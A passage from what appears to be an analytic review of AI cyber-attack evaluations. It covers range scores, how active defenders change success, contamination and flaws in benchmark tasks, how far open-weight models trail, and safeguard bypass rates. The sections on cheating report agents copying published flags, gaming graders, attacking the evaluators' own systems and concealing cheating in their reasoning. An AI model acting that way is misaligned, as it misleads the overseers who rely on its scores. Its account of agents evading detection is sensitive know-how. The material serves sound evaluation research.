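All three intervals for The Last Ones overlap. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved it twice as often as the older one, but two models with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by at least three solves about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which makes a real improvement more likely.

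Chance is much less likely to explain the gap between Sol and the Astra models on Zero Energy. Sol never succeeded, and even a model with a true success rate at the bottom of GPT-6.2 Astra's interval would fail three times in a row less than 2% of the time.

All these intervals describe repeated runs on one network. A company with a well-protected network would rather know what share of such networks GPT-6.2 Astra could take over. For that question the sample size is one, and one success in one attempt gives a 95% interval from 2.5% to 100%. Even that interval assumes that Zero Energy is a random pick from the world's well-protected networks, but UK AISI designed it, left out the cloud and made a mistake in setting it up. Three runs on each of four new networks would improve the estimate much more than another twelve runs on Zero Energy, which would add little.

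### Results from other ranges

Irregular's CyScenarioBench is more varied, with ten long attack scenarios that require an agent to plan, adapt and recover from failures. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27%.

GPT-6 Astra solved every completed run on Zero Energy, UK AISI's range, but failed about four in ten on Irregular's, so its perfect score does not mean that it can reliably complete any long attack. Sol scored zero on Zero Energy but was still capable of some long attacks. Astra did roughly twice as well as Sol across Irregular's ten varied scenarios. On a single difficult network with no partial credit, the same difference in ability can produce a zero for one model and a perfect score for the other, because the weaker model falls just short of completing the attack. Zero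 Energy shows that OpenAI's models gained an important capability between July and November, but it exaggerates how suddenly they improved.

*AgentCyberRange* is broader still, with eight company-like ranges that contain 156 internal machines. It tested six combinations of model and scaffold with the same prompts and budgets. GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex coding agent did best, solving 31.7% of the tasks that begin after an attacker has gained a foothold. The benchmark's 266 tasks equal its 110 flaws in web applications plus its 156 machines, so a success on these tasks appears to mean taking over one machine. The 31.7% therefore measures something different from GPT-5.5's three solves in ten on The Last Ones, and the result remains "far from full compromise" of the networks.

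The builders also gave the agents hints at three levels of detail. The most detailed hints include the layout of the network and which published flaws to use. With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's score rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. It still failed more than half of the tasks, so finding the right flaw was only part of its difficulty. Much of the rest was carrying out the attack and keeping it going across several machines. GPT-5.5 is a model from the spring of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's results elsewhere suggest that the scores would now be considerably higher.

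Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) makes the most dramatic claim, that "autonomous offensive cyber has arrived", and introduces a "Cyber Weapon Index". According to the report, a leading model can carry out all seven stages of an attack on a real network, from gathering information to controlling the network's central accounts. Zero Energy gives some independent support to the broad claim. But Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, sells cyber defence, which the report urges the United States to speed up its work on. An addendum with newer models has already replaced some of the original rankings.

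Booz Allen Hamilton scores models from network traffic, machine logs and intrusion detection alerts, and ignores the model's own account of what it did. A security team would rely on the same evidence during a real attack, so a test built this way could also count how many alarms an agent sets off. The company also argues that a model's risk depends on the tools and scaffold around it, which is hard to dispute given how much budget and scaffold change other scores.

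### What an active defender would change

UK AISI's agents did not have to avoid detection on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. On Zero Energy, automated protection was running on the machines, but no person or AI investigated what it detected. A security team might therefore have stopped many of the successful attacks. In early 2025, Ghanem named poor coverage of monitoring as a weakness of puzzle-based tests.

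How much a defender would matter depends partly on how long the attack takes. Suppose an agent would succeed with probability *S* in *T* hours on a network that nobody watches. Add a security team that has a chance *q* of noticing the intruder in each hour and then needs *r* hours to shut it out. The agent succeeds only if nobody notices it in the first *T* − *r* hours, so its chance of success is

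*P* = *S* × (1 − *q*)^(*T* − *r*)

or simply *S* if the attack takes less time than the response. The following table uses real times from Zero Energy, invented values for the security team, and *S* = 100%:

| Length of attack | *q* = 2%, instant response | *q* = 10%, instant response | *q* = 10%, 8-hour response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest) | 90% | 57% | 100% |
| 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra, median) | 73% | 20% | 46% |
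| 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra, median) | 42% | 1% | 3% |

The two Astra models have indistinguishable success rates on an undefended network. Against a team that has a 10% chance of detecting an intruder each hour and responds at once, the newer model would succeed in about 20% of typical-length attacks and the older one in about 1%. An attacker's speed could therefore decide whether it succeeds against a defended network. The last column shows that defenders also have to act quickly. If an alarm goes off on Friday evening and nobody responds until the next morning, a 10% hourly chance of detection would not stop an attack that takes five hours.

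Real detection depends on what an intruder does rather than happening at a steady hourly rate, and a patient intruder may do little for hours. Penalties for alerts would therefore be informative even without a live defender. Testers could end a run at the first serious alarm, or count only the steps completed before it. A wrong guess could then end the run or the scoring, instead of only using up a few tokens. Larger token budgets would probably help less, because an agent that uses its extra tokens to try more things is also more likely to trigger an alert. They would still help an agent that used them to reason, since reasoning creates no traffic on the target's network.

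The published evidence suggests that current agents would do considerably worse under such rules. Some ranges in *AgentCyberRange* have honeypots (decoys that no legitimate user has a reason to touch) or defensive software on the machines. The design also allows for a monitoring operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour. The agents set off honeypots and left warning signs that a defender could have followed. However, they sometimes adapted their attacks to get past the defensive software, so automated protection alone did not reliably stop them.

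Irregular found a similar pattern in its short tasks on avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, while Astra was clearly ahead on long scenarios and on exploiting flaws. The evasion tasks are only part of a set of 22, so random variation could hide a modest improvement. If the pattern is real, Astra's smallest improvement over Sol was in avoiding detection, the skill that matters most against a monitored network.

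The objection applies less to the many small organisations that have nobody watching their networks, especially at night. For them, an undefended range is the more realistic test. UK AISI's agents also had no reason to be quiet, so the noise they made is weak evidence that they couldn't have avoided it. An agent that can design experiments to get past a protected service might also learn to work more carefully if it were told to or scored on it, but tests in which alarms have no consequences can't show whether it would.

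The objection is still a reason not to treat 12 out of 12 as a success rate for attacks on well-defended organisations. But the result is relevant to real companies, because the Astra models had to get through controls that many of them lack.

Testing against human defenders would be expensive. Someone would have had to watch for at least 124 hours to cover GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, and would have known where to look after the first few. AI defenders are cheaper and can start each run fresh. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* promotes "dynamic" ranges, where an attacking AI and a defending AI operate at the same time. The company, which has a commercial interest in the idea, makes the good point that an undefended test cannot show how an agent behaves when a defender responds to it. Its claim that ranges without a defender "severely underestimate real-world risk" is hard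 to accept as a general rule, since a competent defender should make an attack less likely to succeed. A score from a dynamic range would also depend on the quality of the defending AI, so testers would have to keep the same defender to compare attackers over time.

In April, UK AISI said that it would build ranges with active monitoring, protection on individual machines and real-time responses to attacks. Zero Energy has the protection but no one to respond. The next version will test agents separately from outside the network and from an existing foothold, which should show how much the configuration mistake helped. Recording the time of the first serious alert in each run would take little extra work. A security team would have had about 14 hours to stop GPT-6.2 Astra if it typically set off that alert in the first hour, but even a good team might have been too late if the alert came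 in the last hour.

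## Why a score can overstate or understate capability

The scores in the previous sections are accurate measures of capability only if agents that captured a flag did the hacking the task was meant to require, and agents that failed could not have succeeded under fair conditions. Researchers have tested both assumptions and found neither reliable. Scores on public puzzles often overstate what agents can do, while small budgets, single attempts and faulty tasks can produce scores that understate it.

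### Published solutions

A task is contaminated if the agent has access to its solution. The solution may have been in the model's training data, or the agent may find it online during the test. CAISI points out that an agent can find a solution online even when the task is newer than the model, so using new tasks isn't enough to prevent contamination once someone has published the solutions.

Live competitions avoid both kinds of contamination. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered agents in five of them, using three models and two scaffolds. With up to three attempts at each task, the agents solved 6.3% of the live tasks and 14.4% of those in the older NYU CTF Bench. Public ratings suggest that the two sets are about equally hard, but the ratings are coarse, so difficulty may still explain some of the gap. Lee and colleagues call their evidence suggestive. The models, such as GPT-4.1,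 are old, so the gap is more interesting than the rates themselves.

Lee and colleagues then gave one scaffold a web search tool, which raised its score on NYU CTF Bench from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs showed agents copying a flag from an outside source in 63 cases and following a published solution in eight. Looking up a general technique would not be cheating, and human players search the web too. If the scores cover 180 tasks for each of three models, the gain was 62 solved tasks, and copying could account for nearly all of it. One agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained every flag.

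Another check is to change a known task without changing how to solve it. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) did this with 16 Python puzzles that leading models could already solve, producing 24 versions of each. Adding one type of useless code, with or without renaming everything in the program, left average scores between 81% and 96%. Adding four types at once lowered the average to 64%, or 56% with renaming. Running the puzzles through an obfuscator (a program that makes code hard to read) lowered scores to between 23% and 29%.

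The high scores are good evidence that the models were not just recognising familiar code. The low scores are harder to interpret, because the altered code is more difficult to read and takes more work under a fixed limit of 200,000 tokens. The changes also preserve what the program does, so the flag presumably stays the same, and a model that had memorised it would still pass.

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested for memorisation directly by giving models only a task's description and asking for the flag. The models could produce some flags from picoCTF, the platform for students, but almost none from the NYU set. This is a reason not to blame memorisation for the whole gap between 14.4% and 6.3%. Memorisation may still have raised scores on NYU CTF Bench, since a model can remember how to solve a puzzle without remembering the exact flag, and *Reveree* tested only reverse-engineering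 puzzles.

### How agents obtained their flags

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, August 2026) traced where each flag came from in 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four public sets, including Cybench and InterCode-CTF. AI judges labelled each step in the logs, found where the flag first appeared, and checked whether the agent had attacked the target before then. People decided the 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning. Security researchers re-judged a sample without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solve was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that no attack had taken place.

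The agents recovered 1,056 flags. They obtained 72.9% by carrying out an attack and 10.9% by working out the answer in their reasoning. For the remaining 16.2%, or 171 flags, there was no evidence of either. In 151 of those cases the flag was exposed, so the agent could read it without an attack. Only 17 involved memory or an outside source. Badly built puzzles were therefore a much bigger problem than contamination, at least of the kind this method can detect. If an agent remembered a published solution and then carried it out, the flag would still count as genuine.

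Counting only executed attacks lowered the models' scores by 17 to 23 percentage points. This count is probably too strict, because working out a flag by reasoning is a legitimate way to solve many cryptography puzzles. If those flags also count, the average reduction is about 12 points. The strict count also changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between the two sets of scores, where 1 would mean an identical order.

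Cybench had the highest share of unsupported flags, at 31%, but problems with the set-up may be partly responsible. The median model recovered flags in only 36% of its Cybench runs, although GPT-5.5, one of the six models, had solved 94% of the set in the separate test by Kassianik and colleagues. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to its target, which made an honest solve impossible, and it took the flag from the organisers' published solution. A properly working copy of Cybench might therefore produce more solves and a smaller share of unsupported ones.

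Testers can't easily find these cases by searching for suspicious commands. Milner and colleagues tried a keyword search, but it marked 28% of the flags from executed attacks as suspicious and 29% of the unsupported ones, so it was useless for telling them apart. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one run and a shortcut in another, depending on what came before it.

### Cheating during tests

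UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. The label doesn't imply an intention to deceive, and an agent that comes across an exposed flag hasn't necessarily broken a rule. Common methods included searching for solutions online, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the test software for answers.

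UK AISI used an AI monitor to search the logs of five models for cheating. It had not prompted any of them to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, each model had 475 runs, which matches five attempts at each of the 95 tasks in the institute's suite. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These are lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

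The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, 67 runs against 37, is probably too large to be chance. Models next to each other in the ranking are too close to separate, especially since five attempts at the same task are not independent. UK AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks how developers train a model matters more. CAISI's *Background* describes an earlier study in which Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic researchers made common benchmarks impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models then cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. The two results are compatible if capable models can solve more of the ordinary tasks honestly and so have less need to cheat on them.

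Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning is not much more reliable. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that Sol's reasoning contained no sign of cheating in 40% of cases. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

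The rates measure how often models tried to cheat, not how often cheating was scored as success. UK AISI says that people review the logs behind all its published capability scores and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results. Obvious shortcuts therefore probably didn't inflate the scores in the earlier sections. Reviewers could still have missed some cheating, and outsiders can't check because the tasks are private.

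Successful cheating seems much rarer than attempted cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's own logs and distinguished "solution contamination", in which the agent gets hold of the answer, from "grader gaming", in which it satisfies the automatic check without doing the task. Cheating produced a successful result in at least 0.3% of Cybench logs and 4.8% of logs from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. In the CVE-Bench cases, models knocked a server offline with generic methods instead of using the particular flaw they were supposed to use. Several models found the same loopholes in a few tasks, so much of the 4.8% comes from faults in those tasks that the testers could fix.

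Those logs come from models released up to 2025. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) audited newer results from 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty, using three prompts that ranged from no rule against cheating to a severe one. It reports that, under the prompt without a rule, every pass on five of the tasks came from cheating. One of the five is robust-cbc, a cryptography puzzle that Milner and colleagues also singled out because all six of their models got its flag without carrying out the intended attack. Removing such tasks would improve the accuracy of Cybench scores more than applying an average correction to every model.

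CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends reviewing logs, limiting internet access and stating the rules clearly. CAISI's own review tool, described in its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), gives several AI reviewers the log and the intended solution, then averages their confidence that the agent cheated. CAISI also warns against rules that are too strict. It once told agents not to look up further information about a flaw. Human researchers would normally download the program's source code to study it, so an agent that obeyed could score below its real ability.

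Whether a shortcut should count depends on what the score is for. Copying a published flag wouldn't help an attacker break into a real company, where there is no published answer to copy. Finding an easier flaw than the one the testers intended, as with the extra flags on ExploitGym, could be very useful in a real attack. Testers who want to estimate risk should exclude shortcuts that exist only in the test and separately record those an attacker could also use.

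### One model, three time horizons

Decisions about cheating can matter more than anything the model does honestly. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, not hacking, and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
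| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. That gap equals about 19 months of progress at the 4.2-month doubling time that UK AISI estimated from METR's software data.

None of the three methods shows how Sol would have performed without cheating. Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that it would have failed all of those tasks, while counting them as successes assumes that it would have passed them all. Discarding the attempts left no data on several long tasks, which best show how far a model's ability extends. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. The low estimate is the best basis for a cautious claim about what Sol had demonstrated, but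 a poor basis for arguing that the model couldn't do more. Closing the loopholes and running the tasks again would give a better estimate.

### Small budgets and broken tasks

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that testers should report a curve of success against budget instead of a single score. In its cyber suite, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. The institute found that the tokens needed grow roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes people ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. This is why raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon from about two hours to 14 hours.

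In its earlier study with Irregular, UK AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. In the institute's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million.

Testers can get much of this gain without a sophisticated scaffold. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes three simple changes: more tokens, automatic summaries of earlier work that let a run continue past the model's memory limit, and permission to submit up to 999 answers. The extra submissions are unlikely to help an agent guess a flag, though they would inflate the score on a multiple-choice test. CAISI found that agents often guessed Cybench flags and were never right.

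More computing doesn't fix every failure, though. On hard reverse-engineering puzzles, Benkraouda and colleagues found that agents could map a program's structure but often failed to understand what the program did. Larger budgets and more reasoning seldom helped. Honarvar and colleagues also found that high reasoning settings made little difference in their tests. A low score is better evidence of limited capability if it stays low as the budget rises.

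UK AISI and Irregular also look at cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget per attempt is small, because short runs rarely succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once extra spending mostly prolongs runs that are failing. An attacker with many targets might stop near the lowest point, but one who badly wants a particular target would keep spending, so the budget with the lowest cost per success is not a safe upper limit for a test.

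Some tasks can't be solved. Lee and colleagues found problems with 26 of the 206 tasks in NYU CTF Bench, including missing files and inconsistent set-ups. Other researchers removed ten unsolvable tasks from the 100 in InterCode-CTF. Broken tasks can also lead to cheating. When UK AISI misconfigured a task and made it impossible, the agent tried to get into the institute's own test systems and set off a security alert.

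### What retries add and who has them

An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of at least one success in five independent attempts. But an average of 20% across a whole set of tasks does not imply 67% after five attempts, because tasks differ in difficulty:

| Chance of success per attempt | Average with one attempt | Average with five attempts |
|---|---|---|
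| 20% on every task | 20% | 67% |
| 40% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 20% | 46% |
| 100% on a fifth of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 20% | 20% |

Retries help only where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Testers therefore need results for each task to estimate pass@*k*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. If they ran a task *n* times and *c* runs succeeded, the standard estimate is

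pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of *k* runs that contain no success.

An attacker has the same freedom to retry only in some situations. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, distinguish "non-stateful" targets, which the attacker can reset or copy, from "stateful" ones, which keep the effects of earlier attempts. A program that the attacker has downloaded is non-stateful, so the attacker can study it and start again after each failure without anyone noticing. Stateful targets include a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords and a company network whose defenders respond to an alarm.

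Many real targets fall between the two. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of success per attempt, and each failure has a 50% chance of locking it out permanently. Its chance of succeeding within five attempts is then 33%, compared with 67% if failures never locked it out, and further attempts would add almost nothing. A criminal who doesn't care who the victim is can try again at other organisations. Those attempts aren't fully independent, because a defence that stops the agent at one firm may stop it at the next.

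The attacker also has to know when an attempt has worked. Wei and colleagues point out that this is usually easy in hacking, since the attacker either gains access or doesn't. That makes it practical to keep trying and to use the results to improve the agent.

### What modest computing can add

Wei and colleagues measured how much an attacker could improve an agent with eight hours of computing on one high-end chip, at a total cost of less than $36. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a small open-weight model from 2024, and 36 test tasks from InterCode-CTF. The agent solved 58% of the tasks on a single attempt. The researchers then tried five improvements that needed no help from people or stronger models: allowing more attempts, allowing longer attempts, letting the model revise the task prompt after a failure, training it on its own successes, and letting it redesign its scaffold.

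Letting the model revise the prompt worked best, and the overall gain exceeded 40% of the original score, enough to raise a score of 58% to more than 81%. However, the original score is for one attempt, while the improved score counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. If the model had a 58% chance of solving each task, a second ordinary attempt would raise the score to 82%. The actual gain from ordinary retries was smaller, because tasks differ and the model kept failing some of them. Revising the prompt did better than retrying with the same prompt, but much of the 40% still depends on having several attempts, and an attacker wouldn't get that part of the gain against a stateful target.

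Preparation helps more when the model gets only one attempt. Training on just 33 successful runs improved the model's results on tasks it hadn't seen. Longer training raised its success rate on a single attempt at the practice tasks but made the model's attempts more alike, so it gained less from retries. Training and redesigning the scaffold also used more compute than retrying, which limited what they could achieve on a $36 budget.

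The 40% figure shouldn't be applied to current models, because it comes from an old model tested on a few dozen school-level puzzles. A model that already solves nearly all of them has little room to improve. The experiment is better evidence that a test with one fixed scaffold and one attempt can miss improvements that an attacker could easily afford. Most of the methods work with any model the attacker can use, but training usually requires an open-weight model.

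## Novice users, open-weight models and safeguards

The specialists who test agents choose the scaffold, deal with technical faults and usually switch off the model's safeguards. Most people who might want to rob a company have neither those skills nor access to an unrestricted model from a leading AI company. The real-world importance of a high score therefore depends partly on how much help an agent needs from its user, and on how soon anyone can download a model with similar ability.

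### What AI adds to a person's ability

UK AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a randomised trial measuring uplift, the benefit a person gets from a model's help. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people, ranging from novices to those with technical backgrounds, took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack.

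On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Most of these differences were not statistically significant.

That is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because the trial was small. If half the participants were novices, the 95% margin of error on the difference between those with and without AI could be as large as 22 points, more than the 18-point gain. The failures on the harder chains are more informative, because they show that whatever help the chatbots of 2025 gave was not enough for people to complete a difficult attack.

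Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills or the motivation to continue. In the formula for yearly losses, this uplift would increase *N*, the number of attackers, more than *P*, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

RAND soon updated its findings in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. People with chatbots had spent up to eight hours on the harder challenges and almost never solved them.

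In the second study, the researchers imitated novices instead of recruiting them. They wrote simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge and intervened only when a process hung. The models were also newer than those in the trial, and they worked as agents instead of advising a person. The study can't separate the effects of these two changes, but the switch to agents probably mattered a great deal, since the user no longer had to understand each answer and act on it.

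Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people can probably exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if not already. This goes further than their experiment, because every challenge had a solution and the researchers knew it. A real beginner would have to choose a target, reach it and recognise when the agent was wasting time. In one test run, the model also found and used progress that a different model had left on the target, so the run's time and cost understate what a fresh attack would take. However, an organisation that cleans up badly after one intrusion could give the next attacker the same advantage.

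The researchers think that tests on passive, vulnerable systems are close to saturation. They call for tests with active defenders, even though these are expensive and their results depend on the defenders' skill. Including defenders seems particularly important for estimating what novices could do, because a novice may not notice that the agent has set off an alarm, or may not know how to respond.

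The word "novice" also covers people with different abilities. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied people using AI in a capture-the-flag contest. Participants with little hacking experience but a lot of AI experience achieved competitive scores, while those with moderate hacking experience who were new to AI solved few challenges. The researchers didn't assign AI experience at random, so other differences between the groups may explain some of this. Still, the result is consistent with RAND's study, in which the imitation novice knew nothing useful about hacking but could install and run an agent.

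AI agents still benefited from skilled human direction in early 2026. Calcalist's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets* describes tests in ten scenarios built by Irregular and the security company Wiz. Agents attacked quickly and cheaply when a person gave them a well-defined target, but did much worse when they had to choose targets and priorities themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra was given a goal but no further guidance on Zero Energy, and its results suggest that this weakness has since shrunk, at least within a single network.

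### How far open-weight models trail

Closed models run on servers their developers control, so a developer can monitor use, improve safeguards and ban users. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer permanently loses those options. The delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones therefore gives defenders time to prepare.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measures the delay by finding a closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two releases. It covers GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), and V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek:

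| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

UK AISI puts the lag between open-weight and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate fits GLM-5.2 well but understates the lag for V4-Pro, which got less far through The Last Ones than a closed model released seven months earlier. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities to be similar to those of Opus 4.6.

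If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimates, a model 6 to 10 months behind the trend can complete tasks 23 to 41% as long as the leading model can. For a model 4 to 7 months behind, the range is 36 to 55%. Open-weight models had therefore gained ground but could still be well behind.

UK AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. GLM-5.2 came out two months after those jumps and matched a model from before them. The narrow tasks are also mostly easy by current standards, with only 8 of the 70 in the expert tier. However, the open-weight models matched the same closed models when UK AISI used its full suite and a budget of 50 million tokens. The institute made no special effort at elicitation, so it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly.

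Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes the larger gap on cyber ranges as a sign that open-weight models can look strong on familiar tasks but generalise less well. That is plausible, but UK AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

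Open-weight models may already be more attractive to an attacker who cares about cost. A run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Cheap runs don't help an attacker if they always stall at the same step, but V4-Pro was also far cheaper on tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, at $0.28 per task compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

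### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The next test of the lag came within weeks. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the planned release of its parameters, or weights. They switched off the US models' safeguards to compare what each model could do:

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
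| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws on ExploitBench exploited to run the attacker's own code, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps and came out five months earlier. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. This shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate reliably how often it would, since its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 45%.

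In exploit development, by contrast, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, while the leading US models did so for about half the flaws. The evaluators ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of its overall cyber capability comes from ExploitBench alone. A single number for the open-weight lag would not show that the lag differs between attacking a network and writing an exploit.

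Z.ai's GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its protections because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, a competitor that restricts its most capable models, so independent results are important.

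Those results confirm that GLM-5.3 was a large advance for open-weight models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios from Irregular's CyScenarioBench at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of the ten scenarios in a smaller set. GLM-5.3 thus seems to have come closer to the best closed models at writing exploits than at carrying out long attacks.

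The model's ability to find flaws is harder to judge. In a separate test, Irregular had the model look for flaws that testers had added to open-source programs. Code remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the company examined, and the model repeatedly reproduced such code even when told not to. Remembering a public program could help in a real attack on it, but success that relies on memory is weak evidence of how the model would do with unfamiliar code.

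Epoch AI's newer estimate of the lag is 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). This may be longer than UK AISI's estimate only because the two organisations count the lag differently. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, appear to count back from late October, which would mean that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of late March or April. UK AISI would count from GLM-5.3's release in August, which would make the lag four or five months.

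### What changes when safeguards are on

Turning safeguards off lets a test measure what the model itself can do. With safeguards on, the test measures the product that the public can use, and the score can be very different, as GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals on Cybench showed.

Refusals can also slow people down without stopping them. Half of the participants with AI in RAND's trial were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial used models from 2025, and newer closed models seem to have stronger safeguards. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic chose the techniques and tested its own product, so the results are better evidence that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak than that Claude's would withstand an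 expert.

Other testers met even less resistance from open-weight models. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios, and Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of its attempts at the attacks that UK AISI and CAISI set. V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks but complied after a few repeat attempts.

Z.ai's protections for GLM-5.3 include systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen. The screening and monitoring systems work only where someone chooses to run them. Refusal training stays in the downloaded model, but UK AISI says people with the weights can often reverse it easily.

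Account bans make safeguards on a closed model stronger than a single bypass rate suggests. Suppose an attacker gets past them with probability *b* on each try, and each failure leads to a permanent ban with probability *ℓ*. The chance of ever getting through is

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)*ℓ*)

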